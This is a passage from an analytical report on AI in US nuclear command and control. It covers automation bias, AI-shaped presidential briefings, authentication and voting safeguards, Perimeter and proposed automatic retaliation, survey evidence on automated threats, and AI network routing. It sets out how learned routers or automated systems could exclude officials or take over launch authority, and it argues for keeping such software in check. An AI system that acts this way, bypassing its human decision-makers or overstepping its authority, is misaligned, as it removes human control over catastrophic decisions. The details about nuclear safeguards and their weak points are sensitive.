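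A very accurate system may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers who had seen a planning tool give good answers in hundreds of exercises might stop looking for the rare bad one.

One of the military disasters often cited in this debate occurred in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. According to the Navy's investigation, however, Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian code, while crew members reported a descending one and linked it to a military code.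 On that account, the crew misread correct data under stress more than they rejected a machine's advice. The case is good evidence that people can misjudge a situation even when their screens show accurate information.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the Patriot crew accepted the classification. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had encouraged them to trust the system. The Tornado's identification signal had probably also failed, so the Patriot crew lacked an important way to check the classification. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the plane as a ballistic missile. These cases are better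 examples of automation bias than the Vincennes, but the people involved also lacked the time and information to disagree with the machine.

### Would a president defer to a machine?

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that this worry is misplaced. It argues that political leaders are confident people who would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court nominee, let alone decide on a nuclear strike, and would not blindly follow its advice. It says voters would punish a leader who tried, since only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. The commentary also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

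This is a strong argument against the idea that leaders will hand over the decision to AI, and McGuire's experience supports it. When McGuire suggested in 2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would want to use it that way.

Software can affect the president's decision even if no one defers to it. Suppose planners have 12 options and the STRATCOM commander has time to describe three. If software chooses those three, the president never considers the other nine, and even a president who rejects the option the software recommends is still choosing from its list. Similarly, if a summary written by software omits a doubt, the president cannot weigh it. Erskine and Miller make the related point that AI may displace some of the people in the chain of advice even while humans remain the final judges.

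The order of the options matters too. According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, leaders under time pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the early days, and officials had time to discard them. The commentary's warning is about faster weapons, but this tendency also undermines the claim that advice from AI would have little effect. In a 30-second briefing, the first option listed may be the only one that gets much attention.

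Human staffs have always chosen what a president hears, and nobody has shown that software would choose worse. However, a president can ask a staff officer why an option is missing, and the officer may remember the reason. Shared software could also create false agreement among advisers. If the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the STRATCOM commander all receive summaries from the same model, they may give the president the same advice because of the same error. The president would then have something closer to one opinion than three, even if the underlying intelligence reports contained no undisclosed AI output. The summaries could influence the president's decision whether or not they legally count as "informing" it.

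### Two designs for the same briefing

Suppose satellites detect 30 missiles on the day of an announced Russian exercise, and no radar data has arrived yet. Software could present the situation in two ways.

| | Single recommendation | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| What the president hears | "An attack is under way, with 94 percent confidence. I recommend option three." | "Two satellites show 30 missiles heading here. Radar should confirm or refute this in four minutes. Russia announced a missile exercise for today. Our analysts disagree about whether this is part of it. We do not know what the missiles carry. You can wait for radar and still launch." |
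| Time to say it | About 5 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| What the president can question | The confidence figure | Each source, the disagreement and the deadline |
| Main danger | Hiding a weak judgment behind a precise number | Giving too much to absorb under stress |

The longer version still fits into a 30-second briefing, so lack of time is a weaker argument for the single recommendation than it seems. With the longer version, the president also learns that waiting is possible, which a recommendation to launch would leave out.

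No published experiment seems to have compared these designs for nuclear briefings, but some indirect evidence favors showing disagreement. Repeated runs of a model often give different answers, so a single recommendation may largely reflect chance. An interface could run the model several times and show how the answers split, though answers that agree could still be wrong. Jensen and colleagues also allowed models to reject all the listed options in a small sample of questions. The models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. A display that showed only the chosen option would hide those conditions.

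The crew of the Vincennes had the correct data and still misread it, so more information is not always better. Erskine and Miller's concern about AI that seems human is another reason for caution. People might mistake a fluent explanation for careful judgment, and a list of sources could make bad advice more persuasive if nobody had time to open them. The president should therefore receive brief evidence and be told when the next independent check will arrive.

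A single answer is better for an arrival time or a flight route, because a second program can verify it. The case for showing disagreements and gaps is stronger for an enemy's intentions, but it needs testing. Researchers could adapt the experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran at West Point. Officers would record their own judgment of a simulated attack, then see either a single answer or a display that shows disagreements and gaps, with deliberate errors in some of the advice. The better display would lead officers to reject more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good advice.

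## Authenticating and executing the order

After the president chooses an option, the remaining work is force direction, which means getting the president's order, and no other, to the crews who will carry it out. Most of the steps either compare two codes or require two people to act together, so machine learning has little to offer them. Systems that retaliate automatically would bypass many of the people involved in these steps.

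### From the president's choice to the launch keys

When the president wants to discuss strike options, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command center opens the nuclear decision conference, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This call is more formal than the emergency conference that follows a warning, which does not itself produce an order. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries the "football", a briefcase that holds the list of prepared options and the equipment for reaching the command center.

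The president's identity card, the "biscuit", carries a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency generates daily. The code helps to show that the person on the line is the president. It does not unlock any weapons, though people often call it "the nuclear codes". According to Harvey, the president might communicate the decision to the defense secretary, the head of STRATCOM, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the colonel on duty at the command center or the senior officer aboard an E-6B. The order then goes out as an emergency action message of about 150 characters, which contains the codes that unlock the weapons.

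| Safeguard | What it checks | What it prevents | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president's card | The caller has the right code | An impostor giving the order | A real president acting on a false warning |
| Sealed authenticators in the crews' safes | The codes in the message match | Crews obeying a forged message | Crews obeying a properly coded message that someone sent by mistake |
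| Two-person procedures | Two people act together | One person acting alone | Two people making the same mistake |
| Permissive action links and similar devices | Someone has entered the unlock code | People who have the weapon using it without authority | Misuse by people who also have the code |

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, at first to weapons in Europe, some of which allied forces would have used. Its long-range missiles rely on coded devices in the launch system that do a similar job. Submarines had no such device until 1997. Before then, the Federation of American Scientists notes, a crew that had lost contact with its commanders was still technically able to launch. The change made an unauthorized launch much harder, but it also requires someone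 outside the submarine to survive to send the code.

The silo missiles use a voting system. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers. A crew votes by turning its launch keys at the appointed time, and two votes launch the missiles, so three crews could refuse without stopping the launch. Firing a submarine's missiles reportedly takes four people, including the captain.

Voting can reduce both the risk of missing a genuine order and the risk of accepting a false one. Suppose each of five silo crews has a 90 percent chance of acting on a genuine order and a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly accepting a false one. If the crews err independently, at least two will act on a genuine order 99.95 percent of the time, and at least two will accept a false order only about once in 100,000 times.

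Real checks are often less independent than that. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours, because several people in a row had failed to do required checks.

### Why the checks should be exact

A code either matches or does not. If, for illustration, an authenticator had eight characters, each a letter or a digit, there would be about 2.8 trillion possible codes. A random guess would almost never succeed, while a genuine code that arrived intact would always match. A longer code would be even harder to guess and would hardly affect how often crews rejected a genuine order.

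A learned model cannot offer that. It might use a message's timing, source and format to estimate how likely the message is to be genuine, but someone would have to choose how high that likelihood must be before crews should believe the message. Raising the threshold would reject more false orders but also more genuine ones. If a crew received 30 tests and routine messages a day, a model that mistook 1 in 10,000 of them for a launch order would make that mistake about once a year.

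Using one model for all five crews would also undo the benefit of voting. Any false order the model failed to detect could receive all five votes, so the chance of a wrongful launch in the example above would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

STRATCOM already measures one of the two errors, failing to act on a valid order. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes a 2020 instruction, released under the Freedom of Information Act, that scores command and control by the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit the weapon. A model that rejected 1 percent of valid orders would lower the score by about 1 percent. But the definition does not cover the opposite error, acting on an invalid order. Planners who judged a new authentication tool by this score alone would have a reason to set its threshold for accepting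 orders too low.

Exact checks are also easier to certify, which matters because every organization that designs, develops or modifies nuclear weapon system software must follow the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). Safety engineers were rewriting the criteria in June 2025, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025). Hays quotes a congressional policy statement that lists "the validation of communication from command authorities" among the safeguards that AI should not compromise.

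Exact checks have their own weaknesses. The code on the biscuit shows that the caller has the president's card but doesn't confirm the caller's identity. Bill Clinton reportedly lost the card for months, and after the shooting of Ronald Reagan in 1981 the FBI recovered Reagan's from a hospital trash can. Voice recognition is an unreliable remedy because a wounded or terrified president may not sound normal, and a cloned voice may sound real. An officer who hears an unfamiliar voice has good reason to ask another question, but should still require the code when the voice is familiar.

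A matching code also does not show that the sender meant to send the message. In the exercise Blair described, STRATCOM staff retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Checking codes does not catch this kind of error if staff attach valid codes to the wrong message.

### An alarm that cannot authorize

Mistakes of this kind are the best argument for some anomaly detection. Software could flag events that are formally correct but odd for a person to investigate, such as a launch order with no decision conference before it, or someone opening code equipment at an unusual hour. A written rule would catch the missing conference, but a learned model would be more useful for patterns nobody had thought to write down.

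The detector should have no power to authorize an order. It should not be able to block one either, because that would give a program a veto that even the secretary of defense does not have.

Even a detector that only raises an alarm could do harm. No country has ever sent a real order to launch nuclear missiles, so a model trained on normal traffic might well flag one as highly abnormal. Missile crews could be ready to fire about two minutes after an order arrives, and an alarm on their screens would make them hesitate over a real order. An enemy might also try to trigger the alarm to cause a delay.

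The alerts should therefore go to security staff during routine operations, and to the war room before a message leaves it. Launch crews should not see them. A false alarm then usually takes up some staff time, and the crews still base their decision on the codes.

### Perimeter and the automatic transfer of authority

Codes and keys are of little use if nobody with authority survives to give an order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, better known in the West as Dead Hand, for that situation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe how it worked in *Delegating Destruction*. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked the communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority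 to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

On this account, a person still had to order the launch. Perimeter therefore falls outside the definition Schwartz and Horowitz adopt, under which automated nuclear use requires a computer system that can launch without further human intervention. However, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, cites Perimeter as a case of automated launch.

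It is less clear how much choice the official had. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, maintained that people stayed in control, while some popular accounts describe a fully automatic doomsday machine. The official in the bunker might have known little more than what the sensors and the dead link indicated, and might have had orders to launch in that case. Perimeter's current status is also uncertain. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty, but Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

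Checking whether a link works is normally a technical task. In Perimeter, the result determined who could order a nuclear strike, so the infrastructure took over part of command even though a human would give the final order. The system also could not distinguish a broken link from the death of the leadership.

The United States once had a similar arrangement in its standing orders. From 1957 to 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists, orders codenamed Furtherance called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended major changes. Johnson then revised the orders, partly so that commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

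Furtherance needed no special software because officers would have carried it out, but it left them little to decide. A British prime minister also writes a sealed letter to a submarine's commander in case the government is killed, but can use it to tell the commander not to fire.

Outsiders cannot inspect Perimeter, so Russia itself would have to review it for dangerous faults. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called on all nuclear-armed countries to conduct such reviews and account for AI in them, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*.

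### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In an August 2019 article, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", the American nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz). Their main reason was that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to an attack.

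An enemy might attack if it believed it could kill the president and cut communications before anyone ordered a reply. The deterrence argument for automatic retaliation is that it would remove this incentive, because retaliation would not depend on the president's survival. It might also make leaders more patient, because they would not have to launch on an uncertain warning for fear of losing the chance to reply. Yarynich gave this as a purpose of Perimeter.

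Harvey writes that the United States never adequately solved the problem of a cruise missile that a quiet submarine near the coast could fire at Washington with almost no warning. American submarines at sea would survive such an attack, but the leadership might not, leaving no one with the authority and the codes to give the submarines an order. More protected successors, command posts and communication links would address that problem directly, without handing the decision to a program.

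Russia has a stronger case for automation than the United States because it keeps a larger share of its warheads on land, where they are easier to destroy. The ChinaTalk discussion with Vaddi and McGuire argued that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

The American proposal also seems riskier than Perimeter, which waited for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. A system meant to make up for short warning times would probably have to act on the warning itself, which is much easier to get wrong.

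An automatic system would be worthwhile only if it prevented more nuclear wars than it started. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on the leadership is 1 in 10,000 per year and the system would halve it. If an accidental launch is as bad as an attack, the chance of an accidental launch has to be below 1 in 20,000 per year. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need 60,000 years of realistic operation without an accidental launch to show that. Even if the chance of attack were 1 in 100 per year, they would need 600 years. Simulations could cover that many years, but they would be adequate evidence only if they included faults that nobody had foreseen.

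Activating automatic retaliation only in a crisis would reduce the risk of an accident, but leaders would have to recognize a genuine crisis. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and the program's bias contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983. Leaders who trusted a program like that could activate automatic retaliation when an accidental launch was a greater danger than an attack.

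Few experts support automatic launch. In the CSIS debate, even a speaker who considered AI appropriate across almost the entire NC3 system excluded automated authority to release nuclear weapons.

### Would automated threats work?

A leader might also want automatic launch to support aggression. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could make the threat more credible, because a computer would carry it out regardless of the consequences unless programmed to take them into account. They compare this to a game of chicken in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the car.

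Three British surveys tested the idea. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. In one version, the threat was under human control. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order.

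| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower: strong opposition to defying it was 20%, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
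| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Members of the public each read one of the two versions. Schwartz and Horowitz had the MPs read both, in random order, to get more information from a small sample. After the 2023 survey, they removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. This weakened the contrast between the versions and made the test harder.

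Automation made the MPs less willing to defy Russia, which is puzzling because it did not make them think Russia was more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates of that likelihood when the system was automated, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down. The surveys did not test either explanation.

The effect of automation on MPs is also small in absolute terms, since 9 percent of 117 is 10 or 11 people. Whether it is larger or smaller than the effect of making the threat explicit depends on the measure. *Out of the Loop* reports that, on a seven-point scale, replacing a vague threat with an explicit nuclear one moved the MPs by 0.39 points, and automating the explicit threat moved them by only about 0.18 more. But when Schwartz and Horowitz counted MPs as either willing or unwilling to defy Russia,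 automation accounted for about 9 of the 13 percentage points between the vague threat and the automated one.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) restated the findings for a wider audience in August, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, and called the effects "meaningful but modest". They reported that the public's belief increased by over 13 points, rather than 12.3. The new figure probably comes from the February 2024 survey, because the article mentions more than 1,000 members of the public.

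The August article also discusses whether a government could bluff by claiming to have an automated system it hadn't built. A government could hardly prove such a claim by showing an enemy the source code. The surveys avoided this problem by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. The effect could be smaller in a real crisis, although Schwartz and Horowitz think even a reasonable possibility that the system exists might be enough to worry an opponent.

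The surveys show how the targets of a threat might react, but they provide no direct evidence about whether a leader would make one. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, partly because leaders dislike giving up personal control. MPs are closer to power than the general public, but in Britain the prime minister would lead the response, with lives at stake and much more information than a questionnaire provides.

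The results do not show that automation would benefit the country making the threat, either. Suppose an automated threat cuts the chance that NATO intervenes from 45 to 36 percent, the same drop as among MPs. If Putin kept control and had a 39 percent chance of carrying out the threat, close to the MPs' estimate, the overall chance of nuclear use would be about 18 percent. An automated system that worked exactly as promised would make Russia more likely to get its way in Estonia, but it would also roughly double the chance of nuclear use, to 36 percent.

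## The communications layer

Crews must receive an order before they can check it. The United States uses several kinds of link because each fails in a different way. An explosion can cut a cable, a jammer can drown out a radio signal and a missile can destroy a satellite, but an enemy would find it hard to do all of these at once. AI could help people manage the links, though it would help least with the launch order itself, which is short enough to send by every route.

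### The links and what can stop them

Land lines, including undersea cables, connect fixed sites such as command centers, radar stations and the underground launch centers that control missiles in silos. They carry far more data than radio and are immune to radio jamming. But they cannot reach a bomber in flight or a submarine at sea, and an enemy can find out where many of them end.

Seawater absorbs most radio waves, so orders to submerged submarines go out at very low frequency, which penetrates the water but carries little data. The waves are more than ten kilometers long and need enormous antennas. Deptula, LaPlante and Haddick (2019), in *Modernizing U.S. Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, call the ground transmitters highly vulnerable in a nuclear attack. As a backup, the E-6B aircraft can trail an antenna up to five miles long. A submarine can also float a cabled buoy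 to the surface to receive satellite signals, which carry data faster.

High-frequency radio reaches bombers beyond the horizon by bouncing off an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Nuclear explosions disturb that layer and can also make the air absorb radio signals (blackout) or make the signals flicker (scintillation). Deptula and colleagues write that this disruption could last from minutes to hours.

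Satellites that use extremely high frequencies suffer less from blackout and are harder to jam. The United States uses Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites for these reasons. However, in 2013 China fired a missile to an altitude above 30,000 kilometers, close to these satellites' orbit. The Pentagon concluded that China was probably testing a way to attack them.

| Link | Whom it reaches | Data rate | Resistance to nuclear effects | Status |
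|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land lines and undersea cables | Fixed sites | Highest | No radio blackout, but explosions can cut cables and destroy the buildings they serve | In service |
| Very-low-frequency radio | Submerged submarines and missile launch centers | Lowest | The signal holds up well, but ground transmitters are large fixed targets | In service |
| High-frequency radio | Bombers beyond the horizon | Low | Poor while the upper atmosphere is disturbed | In service |
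| AEHF satellites | Missile crews, bombers, and submarines with an antenna at the surface | Fairly high | Good, if the satellites survive | In service; first two successors due by 2031 |
| Relay aircraft | All three forces | Depends on the radio band | Hardened and mobile, but they need runways and fuel | 16 E-6Bs in service; 31 E-130Js planned |

The Evolved Strategic Satcom program will take over AEHF's nuclear role. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards $2.4B Contract for New Nuclear Command and Control Satellites*, Boeing will build the first two satellites, with an option for two more, and the Space Force plans to start using them by 2032. The contract is worth $2.8 billion, not the $2.4 billion in the headline, according to both the article's text and Space Systems Command, which awarded it.

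Relay aircraft exist because command centers on the ground are easy to find. Deptula and colleagues cite a Pentagon study from the start of the 1960s, which estimated that 35 Soviet missiles had a 90 percent chance of killing the top leaders and destroying the command system. The E-6B now relays orders to submarines and serves as a flying command post that can launch silo-based missiles.

The E-130J, a propeller aircraft based on the C-130 cargo plane, will take over only the submarine job. TWZ's *Navy ‘Doomsday Plane’ Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js* (2026) reports a cost of about $733 million per aircraft, including development, or roughly $23 billion for all 31. Operational testing will begin in June 2033 at the earliest, so Cortino and Murphy's May estimate of a late-2020s replacement is out of date. Contractors are still trying to make the mission equipment light enough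 for the airframe.

The new plane will fly lower and more slowly than the E-6B, but it can use many more airfields, which makes it harder to destroy on the ground. The Navy also has long experience with the type. C-130s did the same job from 1963 to 1993, according to NAVAIR, the Navy's aircraft-buying command. The Air Force is only beginning to plan for a plane to take over the E-6B's other job.

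### Three kinds of traffic

The nuclear system has to carry short launch orders, leadership conferences and bulk sensor data, and each needs something different from the links.

A launch order is about 150 characters long, travels in one direction and has to arrive at least once, though extra copies do no harm. Deptula and colleagues say the telephone system that linked bomber bases in the 1950s was limited to 100 words a minute. Even at that rate, it could have carried a launch order in about 15 seconds, but setting up the connection could take 30 minutes.

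A conference needs a live, two-way link to every participant throughout the call, and a reply that arrives a minute late is nearly useless. Sensor data flows continuously and in bulk. TWZ quoted General Cotton as saying that STRATCOM would lose terabytes of data without AI to process them. A 10-megabit-per-second link would take about nine days to send one terabyte.

Suppose, for illustration, that three independent paths lead from the Pentagon to a missile crew and that they work with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Sending an order on the best path alone gives it a 90 percent chance of arriving. If the Pentagon sends it on all three, it fails to arrive only when every path fails:

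0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015

The chance of success is therefore 98.5 percent. Software that always detected which paths were working could not raise it, because no path works in the remaining 1.5 percent of cases.

Sending an order over several paths at once weakens Major General Neuman's case for having AI choose the fastest and most secure one. He was worried that some paths might be compromised, but an enemy who controls one path can only delay or destroy the copy on it, and the other copies still get through. Choosing a path makes more sense when transmitting has a drawback, for example if an aircraft would reveal its position by using its radio.

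Path selection matters more for a conference call. Suppose 12 officials each have three such paths to the call and all the links fail independently. If everyone uses only their best path, the chance that all 12 are connected is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. If software moves each person to a working path, the chance rises to about 83 percent.

Choosing among paths matters most for bulk data, because duplicate copies take up capacity that other data needs. Suppose three paths can each carry one sensor feed, fail independently, and deliver with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Sending the same feed on all three delivers 0.985 feeds on average, while sending a different feed on each delivers 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.1. The second option delivers more than twice as much data, but a person or an automated system has to choose which feed gets the most reliable path.

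These figures assume the paths fail independently. If there were also a 5 percent chance that a single event would disable all three, the order's chance of arriving would fall from 98.5 to about 94 percent. Adding more paths with the same weakness could not raise it above 95 percent. Deptula and colleagues point out that parts of NC3 depend on civilian electricity, which is one possible shared weakness. Routing software that controls every path would be another.

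### One circuit card and 50 missiles

On October 23, 2010, a fault in one launch center at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming disrupted communications between 50 Minuteman III missiles and all five of their launch centers for about 45 minutes. The missiles made up one-ninth of the American silo force at the time.

The launch centers take turns electronically querying the missiles to check their condition. In *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), an Air Force spokesman explained that the glitch occurred because one center had transmitted in the wrong time slot. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people trying to talk at once on the same walkie-talkie channel.

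Early reports disagreed about the cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) placed the glitch in the underground cable system, while Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) described a power failure, which the Air Force denied. Burns (2013), in *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*, reported that investigators eventually traced the problem to a replacement circuit card that sat an eighth of an inch out of its slot. The same problem had occurred in 1998, and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations that followed. One recommendation was to lay a straightedge across the cards after replacing one, which the investigators thought might have prevented the 2010 failure.

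The crews had several backups. They switched control of all 50 missiles to one launch center, which would normally control ten. Normal communications returned once they isolated and shut down the faulty center, according to the general quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*. Security teams checked every launch site in person, which took several hours. Officials said an airborne crew could have taken over from the ground crews if the president had ordered a launch.

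Accounts differ on how much control the Air Force lost. The Air Force said the missiles' wartime capability was never affected, and a spokesman told the Associated Press (2010) that crews could still monitor the missiles' security. But the journalist Marc Ambinder, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, reported that security systems in the missile network had also gone down. Cronk's account gives some support to Ambinder's report, since the spokesman said the crews had received information they could not verify. Sending people to all 50 sites would have been sensible in either case.

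The Air Force's claim about wartime capability also seems to rely partly on the airborne backup. The five launch centers shared a network, so a fault in one could disrupt the others, and they provided less redundancy than their number suggested. The aircraft could bypass the faulty network by radio. The E-130J will take over the E-6B's jobs except for launching silo missiles from the air, so the Air Force needs its own replacement ready before the E-6Bs retire.

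### What AI could do in the network

AI could help with routing, interference detection, network repair and spectrum management, which means assigning frequencies and time slots so that transmitters do not interfere with each other.

| Job | Rule-based method | Learned method | Public status of the learned method in NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Try links in a fixed order, moving on when no receipt arrives | Predict which link will fail and move traffic beforehand | Proposed |
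| Spectrum management | Follow a fixed plan, or test a list of frequencies and use the clearest | Predict which frequencies will stay clear | Proposed |
| Interference detection | Raise an alarm when noise passes a set level | Recognize the pattern of a jammer or a failing part | Proposed |
| Network repair | Cut off any station that transmits out of turn | Diagnose unfamiliar faults and try out fixes | Proposed; research under way for other military networks |

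Ordinary networks already use all four rule-based methods. Public accounts confirm that NC3 uses fixed time slots and sends orders by several routes, but most other details are classified.

The evidence for machine learning in nuclear communications consists of proposals and related projects. Hays suggests that AI could detect disruptions, reroute traffic and restore service faster than people can. He cites work by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on software agents that defend military networks on their own. He also writes that the design of AEHF's successor allows for adding AI later, which could help spot anomalies and manage communications as conditions change. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System uses AI and networks that can pass data along alternative routes, but the Air Force has not formally made it part of nuclear operations.

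Machine learning is most promising where conditions vary in complicated ways and data is plentiful. High-frequency radio is a good candidate because the best frequency changes with the time of day and solar activity, and operators could record the results every day for years. A model trained on those records might well produce better frequency choices than a fixed plan.

Such a model would have far less data on nuclear war. The United States agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so modern radios have never operated near a real atmospheric nuclear explosion. A model could therefore keep recommending a frequency that worked well in peacetime, even after an explosion had changed the atmosphere. Horowitz and colleagues note that fixed rules can also fail in unforeseen conditions. For launch orders, though, a simple fallback is to ignore the predictions and transmit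 on every link.

Even peacetime data may be hard to assemble. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) quotes Cotton as saying that STRATCOM had "a long way to go" in centralizing its data, which came in many formats. A routing model would need records from the separate organizations that own the cables, satellites and aircraft.

Interference detection could save time, but a wrong diagnosis might be dangerous. A link can fail because of jamming, a storm, a cyberattack or a loose circuit card. Cortino and Murphy warn that leaders could mistake AI-enabled harassment of NC3 subsystems for an attack on the country's nuclear capabilities, and might blame the wrong country. A program that labelled an ordinary fault as jamming could cause the same alarm.

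A model would also have more examples of some faults than of others. John Noonan, a former missile officer, told an audience that he had seen communications with a single missile fail three or four times in 300 alert shifts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A model could learn a lot from such routine faults across the whole force. Failures that affect an entire squadron are much rarer, and they are the most likely to look like an attack. The detector should therefore report its measurements, such as which station transmitted and when, and label any explanation as a guess.

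The Warren case favors a simple rule for repair. A program that disconnected any launch center transmitting outside its time slot might have stopped the disruption within seconds. A learned model could help with faults that no rule covers, but this fault had happened before, so a rule could have covered it. Even faster repair would have been less useful than the straightedge, which might have prevented the fault.

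Automatic repair can also affect command. Disconnecting a launch center stops its crew from taking part in the launch vote. If a program disconnected four of the five centers during an attack, it could affect whether the squadron could launch, even though each disconnection was a technical repair. Engineers could let the program disconnect one center on its own and require an officer's approval to disconnect more.

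### How a router could shift authority

Authentication codes prevent routing software from forging an order, because the software has never had the sealed codes that crews check. Hays writes that the codes are also time-sensitive, which should stop anyone from storing an order and resending it later.

But a valid code does not show when the message should have arrived or who else should have received it. Blair's timetable leaves a margin of three minutes at most, so if a router delayed the order by four minutes, some missiles could still be in their silos when the first warheads arrived, even though the codes were valid.

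Receipts can reveal a delayed or missing message when the receiver can answer. A submarine usually stays silent to avoid giving away its position, so operators can instead send it test messages on a fixed schedule, and its crew will notice a gap. Sending copies of every order through several routers with separate software would also prevent one faulty program from stopping them all.

A conference is harder to protect because one missing participant can worsen the advice the president receives, even if nothing is forged or delayed. Hays warns that software that reconfigures communications could accidentally bypass key decision-makers and cause a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority. Devolution normally means a planned transfer of authority to a successor or subordinate, but Hays is describing one that happens in practice without anyone ordering it.

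Suppose engineers have trained the routing software to keep the average sound quality high, and an attack destroys some of the links while a dozen officials are on a call. The secretary of defense is in a moving car with a poor connection. The software drops the secretary because doing so raises the average. The president now hears only from people with good connections, who are likely to be military officers in well-equipped command centers.

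A routing error could also trigger a formal transfer of authority. According to Hays, if the command centers on the ground stop working, a general or admiral aboard the airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. The officer might infer from silence that the ground centers are gone, when routing software had in fact wrongly steered traffic around a center that was still working. A broken link could cause a similar error in the Soviet Perimeter system. The American procedures may well require stronger evidence than silence, but outsiders cannot check.

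Not all of the problem comes from AI. No AI was involved when the advisers in Blair's accounts failed to join the conference, and the 28 and 83 percent figures suggest that automatic switching could bring more of them into the call. A fixed rule that dropped the weakest connection would exclude the secretary just as the learned model would. But officials could read that rule in peacetime and object to it, whereas a learned preference for dropping certain people might appear only under an unusual combination of failures. Hays cites no case in which routing software has excluded a leader, so his warning is an inference.

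The risk would be much lower if a learned router could only propose changes and a small rule-based program checked them. That program would block any change that disconnected a protected person while a working path to them remained. When capacity ran short, the system would first cut sensor feeds not needed for the conference and then reduce everyone's sound quality. The president would see on a display who was missing from the conference, and any transfer of command would require confirmation over a link that the router did not control.

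Proof would be valuable here because testing could not cover every combination of working and failed links. Twelve people with three links each have 36 links in total, and if each link either works or fails, there are about 69 billion combinations. Engineers may be able to prove that a small checking program never drops a protected person in any of them.

The checking program would still need a list of protected people, ranked in case there isn't enough capacity for all of them. The president should approve that ranking in advance, even though engineers will store it in a router.

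## The computing layer

The links deliver data, and computers at each end turn it into reports, displays and orders. In November 1979 and June 1980, these computers produced the best-known American false alarms while the sensors were working properly. Engineers could bring AI into this layer by installing learned models on the machines, or by using AI to write and check programs that contain no AI. The evidence for the second use is much stronger.

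### From the sensor to the launch center

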